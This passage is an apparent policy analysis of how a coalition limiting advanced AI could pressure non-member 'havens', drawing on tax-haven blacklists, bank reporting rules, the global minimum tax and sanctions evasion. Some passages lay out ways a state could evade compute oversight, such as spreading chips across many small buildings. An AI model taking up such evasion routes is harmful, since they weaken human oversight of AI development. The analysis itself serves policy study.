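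MIRI expects members to restrict raw materials and other inputs for an outsider's AI industry, which could include generators and cooling equipment. Stopping fuel would be much harsher, because an island that burns imported oil would have to cut power to homes and hospitals as well as to the chips. Its government might also give the data centre priority for the remaining power.

Cutting off skilled people would hinder a research programme more than a host. Any country with a modern telecoms industry has engineers who can keep servers running, or can train some in a year or two. Researchers who can design better AI are much rarer, though members' police cannot reach those who have already emigrated.

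Most very small states could not afford to become large hosts without foreign help. The plan for 100,000 chips at Ekibastuz, Kazakhstan, involves $10 billion of investment, more than Barbados produces in a year. Members could tell their banks and cloud companies not to invest, but that would have little effect on a Gulf state whose sovereign wealth fund can pay for the whole project. Members could still freeze the part of the fund's money that is in their markets.

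If the host is in the business for money, its weak point is its customers. Companies renting 100,000 chips all year at $2 per chip per hour would pay about $1.75 billion. Most of these customers would be in member states or want to do business there, so they would leave when renting from the host became illegal. A coalition could not put this pressure on a secret government project, which has no customers.

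Protection is the hardest requirement to judge. A host's data centres are large, fixed targets, and a small state couldn't defend them against a determined great power. Even a nearby war could drive investors away. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. If one superpower stayed outside the coalition, it might protect a useful host as well as supply it. If both superpowers were members, a haven would need Russia or another nuclear power to take a serious risk to protect it.

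### How many chips would be enough?

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in their draft. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their maximum speed, and they call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. The time falls in proportion to the number of chips, so 100 would take 117 days.

The table extends this to larger clusters to show at what size a haven becomes dangerous. It includes a larger run of 10^26 FLOP, the level above which California's 2025 law on advanced AI treats a model as "frontier". The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard it is to find a cluster of each size.

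| H100s | Cost of the chips | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Can it be found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 22 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 140 kW | 117 days | 32 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 MW | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 14 MW | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably fairly easy |
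| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 140 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

An outsider could break the draft's limit with an undetected cluster. This would take four months with 100 chips or 12 days with 1,000, and the hardware would cost less than many office buildings. Smugglers have brought hundreds of times as many chips into China.

That is less alarming than it sounds, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expected models trained with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than three years for the larger run, and most of the chips might fail before it finished. To finish within four months, a haven would need about 10,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site of that size. Better algorithms lower all these requirements each year. If efficiency tripled every year,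 a run that first needed 10,000 chips would need about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two.

The judgements in the last column may also be too optimistic for a non-signatory state. Scher and colleagues mainly discuss how members would find and register chips at home, where the police can demand sales records, interview technicians and search buildings. They expect local authorities to help with the smaller sites, but a haven's authorities might be helping to hide them. The coalition would then have to rely on satellites, electricity use, suppliers' records and people willing to talk.

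A data centre would also stand out more in a small state. A 14-megawatt site would use nearly a tenth of Barbados's electricity at peak times and be one of the largest buildings on the island. In Malaysia it would use less than a thousandth and stand among many similar buildings. The coalition could easily find a data centre in a large host, but it would also need to know whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model or answering a bank's customers, which satellite images can't show.

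A haven could try to hide its chips by dividing them among many buildings. If it put 1,000 chips in 63 buildings, with no more than 16 in each, no building would use enough power to attract attention. Training one model across all of them would be slow, but many small experiments with algorithms don't need the buildings to be connected.

### Which pressure works on which haven?

Chip denial works best on a country that has no chips and wants to become a host. More than 150 countries are in roughly that position, and few could pay for 10,000 chips on the black market without someone noticing. Most of them also had no plans to buy chips, so they lose little when members refuse to sell. Refusal therefore keeps these countries harmless but gives them hardly any reason to sign the agreement.

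An established host has much more to lose, because members could threaten its customers, foreign investors, jobs and usually a wider export industry. But if the threat fails, the coalition faces a hostile government with tens of thousands of H100s that will keep working for years. MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and expects their dependence on trade with the United States or China to persuade them. The best time to apply that pressure is before the chips arrive. A supplier could make joining the agreement a condition of the first large sale, or keep ownership of the chips and a way to turn them off remotely.

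Transit states are vulnerable because a supplier that suspects one can stop shipping there immediately, but this would also cut off innocent buyers in the same port. With chip tracking, a coalition could suspend sales only to the companies whose chips go missing. If the transit state has joined the treaty, this is enforcement against a member rather than pressure on an outsider.

Denying chips or striking a data centre would not affect a legal haven that has no hardware. Members could refuse to rent computing power to companies registered there, but the companies could register somewhere else within days. The draft's ban on helping with prohibited research would still cover members' citizens who worked for these companies, and members could stop their own banks from handling the companies' money. These measures target people and businesses and put little pressure on the haven's government,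 which may only have declined to pass a law.

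## How well has pressure worked on earlier havens?

Governments have previously pressured small jurisdictions that refused to pass laws, mostly in tax and banking. A tax haven has much in common with a legal haven for AI. It earns money from foreigners by offering secrecy or low taxes, and it can harm other countries without breaking any promise to them. Rich countries have been trying to change tax havens' laws since the late 1990s, and economists have measured some of the results.

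### Two blacklists from 2000

In June 2000, two international bodies each published a list of jurisdictions whose laws they wanted changed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, objected to places that attracted foreign wealth with secrecy and little or no tax. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, objected to places with weak laws for detecting and punishing it.

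The OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000) listed 35 tax havens. The OECD had started with 47 candidates, cleared six, and left out another six that promised reforms just before publication. Being on the list carried no penalty, but the 35 had until 31 July 2001 to promise publicly to end their harmful tax practices by the end of 2005. Any that refused would go on a second list, and OECD members could then take joint measures against them.

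The OECD soon weakened this threat. In May 2001 the new Bush administration withdrew its support for much of the project. *The Death of Tax Havens* (Hishikawa) reports that the OECD extended the deadline to February 2002 and postponed joint measures until April 2003. According to *Offshore Survey* (Owen 2002), the OECD also dropped one of its main tests, whether foreign companies did any substantial business in the haven. A haven could now stay off the second list mainly by promising to be more transparent and to exchange tax information.

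Most havens made that promise. Only seven were still refusing when the second list came out in April 2002, and Tax Analysts (2007) counted 27 of the original 35 as committed by 2007.

The promises committed the havens to little. Many havens made theirs conditional on OECD members such as Switzerland and Luxembourg accepting the same rules. Both countries had abstained when the OECD approved the project in 1998, and the OECD's report identified 47 potentially harmful tax regimes in member countries. *Havens in a Storm*, Sharman's study based on interviews in 22 countries, concludes that the small states won. They persuaded an international audience that the OECD was betraying its own values and avoided common regulation. A coalition led by the two countries with the most AI chips should expect the same argument from any small state it threatens.

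The FATF got faster results. It examined 47 jurisdictions and listed 15 in 2000 and another 8 in 2001, according to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*. Within eight months, seven of the first 15, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel and Panama, had passed most or all of the laws it wanted (FATF 2001). The last country came off the list in October 2006.

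The FATF had the advantage of working through banks. It advised financial institutions to give "special attention" to transactions with listed places, which made every payment slower and more expensive to check. A large New York bank loses little by dropping a small Bahamian bank as a customer, but the small bank can't easily make dollar payments without an account at a bank like that. Sharman studied seven tax havens and found that blacklisting damaged their reputation among investors. Their governments complied because money was leaving or they feared it would.

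Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, 400 offshore shell banks and hardly any other industry, held out longer. Several large international banks stopped handling dollar payments to it in 1999. In December 2001 it became the first jurisdiction to face the FATF's counter-measures, which included closer monitoring and reporting of its transactions, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Nauru in deep FATF water*. Nauru eventually abolished the banks, and the FATF took it off the list in October 2005, almost four years after the counter-measures began.

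Researchers disagree about how much the new laws changed. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, describe the result as a mix of full, partial and no compliance. They add that FATF members suspended the process largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund strongly criticised it.

*Global Shell Games* (2014), an experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, gives a more favourable picture of one important rule. The researchers posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world, asking them to set up a company that would hide its owner. Firms in tax havens insisted on proof of identity more often than firms in rich countries did. The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the blacklist, because the havens also faced other pressure in the following decade. But it suggests that laws passed under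 pressure can change what businesses do, and that the countries applying the pressure may neglect their own rules.

### Bank secrecy after 2009

The OECD havens' promises to exchange information had little effect until the financial crisis, because most havens declined to sign the treaties that would put those promises into practice. The crisis left rich countries urgently needing tax revenue, and in April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened sanctions. The OECD named 42 havens that fell short and required each to sign at least 12 treaties. All of them agreed within five days. By the end of the year they had signed more than 300, though almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens and did nothing for countries losing tax.

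The treaties were also weak. A tax authority could request information only about a specific person it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under its treaties between 2006 and 2010, while one Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

*The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) measured how the treaties affected deposits. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects data from banks around the world, gave Johannesen and Zucman confidential quarterly figures for 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. The figures showed, for example, how much French residents held in Switzerland. Johannesen and Zucman compared changes in deposits for pairs of countries that signed a treaty with changes for pairs that did not. They controlled for permanent differences between pairs, such as distance, and for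 events that affected all pairs, such as the financial crisis.

A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent, but some deposits belonged to companies that the treaties did not affect. If tax evaders owned half the money, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, they withdrew about 22 percent of theirs. Most left their money where it was, perhaps because they thought detection was still unlikely.

Most of the money that left went to other havens. Total deposits in tax havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2 percent in havens that had no treaty with it, and had no clear effect on their deposits in havens that did.

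Deposits grew most in the least cooperative havens. Some havens also took part in an EU scheme that taxed the interest EU residents earned there. In havens with neither a treaty nor the EU tax, each additional treaty elsewhere raised deposits by 1.8 percent, so ten would raise them by about 20 percent. Between 2007 and 2011, Cyprus signed only two treaties that met the OECD's standard and its deposits grew by 60 percent, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15 percent.

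To check whether cooperative havens were losing business for other reasons, Johannesen and Zucman looked at deposits between banks, which have no role in personal tax evasion, and found that the treaties had no effect on them. The evidence that money moved to other havens is less robust than the evidence that it left cooperative ones. When they allowed for separate yearly changes in every haven and every depositor's country, they could no longer detect the movement between havens. Their data also exclude shares and bonds, which made up about three quarters of foreigners' wealth in Switzerland.

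The 12-treaty rule gave havens a reason to sign as few treaties as possible, because customers would pay for whatever secrecy remained. Johannesen and Zucman therefore favour one agreement that covers all havens at once. For AI, persuading hosts one at a time could similarly enrich the last holdout, raising *h* in the joining condition.

### Making banks report their customers

In 2010 the United States passed a law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, that put the pressure directly on banks. It requires foreign financial institutions to report their American customers to the US tax authority. Those that refuse lose 30 percent of certain payments they receive from the United States. A bank that earned $100 million a year in American interest and dividends would lose $30 million, probably far more than it made from tax evaders. Almost all banks agreed to report.

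Other countries followed with the Common Reporting Standard, under which banks report foreign customers' accounts every year, without waiting for a request. Most participants started exchanging the data in 2017 or 2018. In 2024, participants exchanged information on 171 million accounts containing nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025).

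This had a much larger effect than the treaties. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched about 650,000 bank reports a year to Danish tax records and international bank transfers. They estimated what had happened to the wealth that Danes would otherwise have hidden abroad in their own names:

| What happened to the wealth | Share |
|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | 44% |
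| Owners kept it abroad but began declaring it | 20% |
| The tax authority could now see it, but most owners still hadn't declared it | 12% |
| It was still hidden | 24% |

Boas and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of about 70 percent in the tax lost to offshore evasion, with a range of 56 to 95 percent because their estimates of how people responded are uncertain. They have less complete evidence on wealth held through companies, which is almost half of the wealth that banks report, but think the improvement there was similar. They caution that the results apply best to countries with well-funded tax authorities.

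Some banks still fail to report accounts held by foreigners. Boas and colleagues looked at Danes who regularly transferred money to or from their own foreign accounts, which the banks should have reported. In close to 30 percent of these cases, the Danish authorities had received no report. The Danish authorities could not easily inspect or fine a foreign bank, and the government that could would gain no revenue by doing so.

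Customers can also exploit gaps in the rules. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, reports that havens disclose about 40 percent less wealth than researchers estimate they hold. Leaked records from an Isle of Man bank showed that the bank did not have to report 81 percent of the wealth that clients from participating countries kept there. The duty to report it fell on smaller firms, some of which the clients controlled. Other people bought property, which the standard does not yet cover. About 9 percent of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British real estate.

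The largest gap is the United States, which runs its own system and has never joined the common standard. *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that foreign deposits in tax havens fell by about $45 billion soon after the standard was introduced, while those in the United States rose by about $55 billion. The United States had forced banks around the world to report on its citizens, but it became an attractive place for foreigners to keep money, and no other country could threaten American banks with the loss of access to the dollar.

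### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax removes a haven's reward for undertaxing multinational companies. More than 140 governments have helped design it. Crowe's *OECD Pillar 2 Side-by-Side Package* explains that the tax applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15 percent in each country where they operate. If a haven charges less, other countries can collect the difference.

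Suppose a French company's subsidiary earns $100 million in a haven and pays 5 percent tax. It has no staff or buildings there, so no deductions apply, and the $5 million it pays is $10 million below the minimum. The haven can collect the shortfall first, through its own top-up tax. If it doesn't, France can collect it from the parent company. If France hadn't adopted the rules, other countries where the group operates could collect the $10 million, divided according to each country's share of the group's employees and physical property.

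| Who applies a top-up tax | Haven receives | Others receive | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| The haven | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |
| France, if the haven doesn't | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Other countries, if neither does | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |

Once enough other countries apply the rules, the company pays $15 million whatever the haven does. The haven can't attract the company by refusing to tax it, and gives up $10 million if it tries. As these incentives would lead us to expect, Bermuda, the Bahamas, Barbados and Jersey, which used to charge many such companies little or nothing, have introduced 15 percent taxes on large multinationals.

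The United States did not adopt the rules, and it objected to other countries using them to tax American companies. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on companies and investors from countries that taxed American companies this way. In June the other G7 governments agreed to an exemption, and Republicans in Congress dropped the tax. The official reason was that existing American law was "sufficiently robust", according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). The wider group of governments approved the exemption on 5 January 2026.

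Groups with an American parent have been exempt from other countries' top-up taxes since 1 January, but still have to pay a haven's own top-up tax (EY, 2026). If the parent in the example were American and the haven had no top-up tax, no other country could use these rules to collect the $10 million. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but applies it to a group's combined results from all countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low taxes in a haven. A haven can therefore compete for American companies again by abolishing its top-up tax.

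The exemption weakens the minimum tax but leaves it in force for European and Asian companies. An AI agreement would fail if it exempted American companies in the same way, because they have most of the world's AI computing power.

Members could borrow the idea for ordinary commercial AI. If a developer saved $40 million a year by moving to a country without safety rules, members could make the move unprofitable by charging it the same amount to sell in their markets. They would waive the charge once the host country adopted the rules. A government can replace lost tax with money collected elsewhere, but a fee doesn't make a dangerous system safe, so this would not work for the most dangerous projects.

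### Trade with Russia through third countries

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States and their allies banned the export of many goods to Russia, including chips and other electronics used in weapons. Many countries did not join them. Exports from the EU to Kyrgyzstan, which shares a customs union with Russia, grew roughly tenfold between 2021 and 2023. Kyrgyz demand does not explain growth that large, which suggests that many of the goods went on to Russia.

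In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov used monthly trade data to show that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply after the invasion, especially exports of sanctioned goods. The extra trade could have replaced only a small part of the direct exports that Russia had lost.

China and Hong Kong supplied much more of the electronics. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 percent below pre-sanctions levels. Many of the components came from Western companies. A customs officer in Germany could approve a shipment to a trader in Hong Kong without knowing where it would go next.

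On 22 December 2023 President Biden authorized the US Treasury to cut a foreign bank off from the American financial system if it handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. This was a secondary sanction, a penalty on a third party for dealing with a sanctioned one. In June 2024 the Treasury extended the threat to cover transactions with most of the Russian companies and banks it had already sanctioned.

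Trade fell almost immediately. Turkey's exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier. China's total exports to Russia in March were 16 percent lower, their first fall since mid-2022. Its monthly exports of the goods most useful for making weapons peaked at more than $600 million in December 2023 and were closer to $300 million by spring. The United States had to punish hardly any banks, because large Chinese and Turkish banks earned far more from the rest of the world than from Russia and so delayed or refused Russian payments on their own.

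These figures don't isolate the effect of the threat, since Russian demand also changed and December was an unusually high starting point. The threat is still the most likely main cause, given the timing and the banks' own behaviour.

The effect on China's overall trade did not last, and its exports to Russia were 4 percent higher in 2024 than in 2023. Traders found small regional banks that did little business in dollars, and hired intermediaries to hide the Russian customer. The threat made the trade slower and more expensive, but its effect on each bank depended on how much the bank needed dollars. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Kyrgyzstan's Keremet Bank, which it accused of helping Russia evade sanctions. A small bank like this has less to lose than a large Chinese one, and traders can replace it with another.

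### Can chip and cloud companies play the role of the banks?

Pressure on havens has worked best when applied through a business that the haven needed and could not replace. A global bank values its access to dollars far more than it values tax evaders or Russian traders as customers, and it can refuse them without waiting for its government to sign anything. When threatened directly, haven governments have made promises faster than they have delivered results, because they can sign treaties and then enforce them weakly.

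In AI, the chip suppliers are in an even stronger position than the banks, because there are thousands of banks but only a handful of chip suppliers. A coalition could require every data centre operator in the world to report its large customers or lose its supply of new chips. An operator would have the same reason to comply as a bank facing the 30 percent American charge. The new American rule on remote access already uses chip sales in a similar way.

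A bank needs access to dollars every day, whereas a data centre can keep running for years on the chips it has. A threat to cut off chip supplies is therefore strong against a company that plans to expand but weak against a government laboratory that already has enough hardware. Access to cloud computing is more like access to dollars, because a provider can close a customer's account at once. A coalition that included the United States could reach most of the market for rented computing power through a few American companies.

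Reporting by foreign companies would also be unreliable. In the Danish data, banks failed to report about 17 percent of the wealth that Danes held abroad, even though the banks' governments had agreed to the rules. If data centres failed to report the same share, the coalition would miss about one in six large training runs. It would probably miss more in an outside state whose government was helping to hide them. Inspectors could reduce underreporting in member states, and chip makers could help by checking each operator's reports against the number of chips it had bought from them.

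Business would also move to places the rules did not cover. An AI company that rents computing power could switch to a data centre in another country within days, as a depositor could switch banks. Moving the data centres themselves would take much longer, because a new host country would need buildings, electricity and chips. That delay would give a coalition more time to act than tax authorities had.

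The United States became the strongest enforcer of bank reporting but also the largest gap in the common standard. A superpower outside an AI coalition could likewise pressure small hosts while welcoming their customers. It could also threaten to retaliate until the members exempted its companies. The United States did this over the minimum tax and won a larger concession than any small tax haven ever has.

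### When a 70 percent reduction is not enough

Tax authorities can be pleased with a 70 percent reduction in evasion, because every dollar they recover is useful even if they never find the rest. A partial reduction also helps with lesser AI harms such as fraud, but it isn't enough for superintelligence, because a single remaining project might cause a disaster.

Suppose five outside projects would each lead to superintelligence unless stopped, and pressure has an independent 70 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one continues is then 83 percent. To reduce that to 10 percent, pressure would need about a 98 percent chance of stopping each project. None of the measures against tax havens or trade with Russia has come close to that success rate.

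A 70 percent cut in computing power may not help much either. If a coalition reduced a haven's supply from 100,000 H100s to 30,000, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 39 days instead of 12. The coalition would have to remove more than 98 percent of the chips to make the same run last two years.

Relocation could also be worse for AI than for tax. A government loses about the same tax on a hidden deposit whether it is in Cyprus or Singapore. But ten hosts with 10,000 chips each would struggle to train one large model together, while a single host with all 100,000 could do it in days. Partial pressure that drove customers and investors from nine of those hosts to the tenth might therefore produce a more dangerous project than no pressure would. However, the coalition could find the remaining host more easily and concentrate its efforts there.

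The tax campaign also had far more time. Most of the large havens started automatic reporting eighteen years after the OECD's list of 2000, and in the meantime governments could try weak treaties, watch the money move and write better rules. A coalition starting with a similar list of uncooperative AI hosts might not have time for a second attempt. Johannesen and Zucman's case for covering all havens at once is therefore stronger for AI than it was for bank secrecy.
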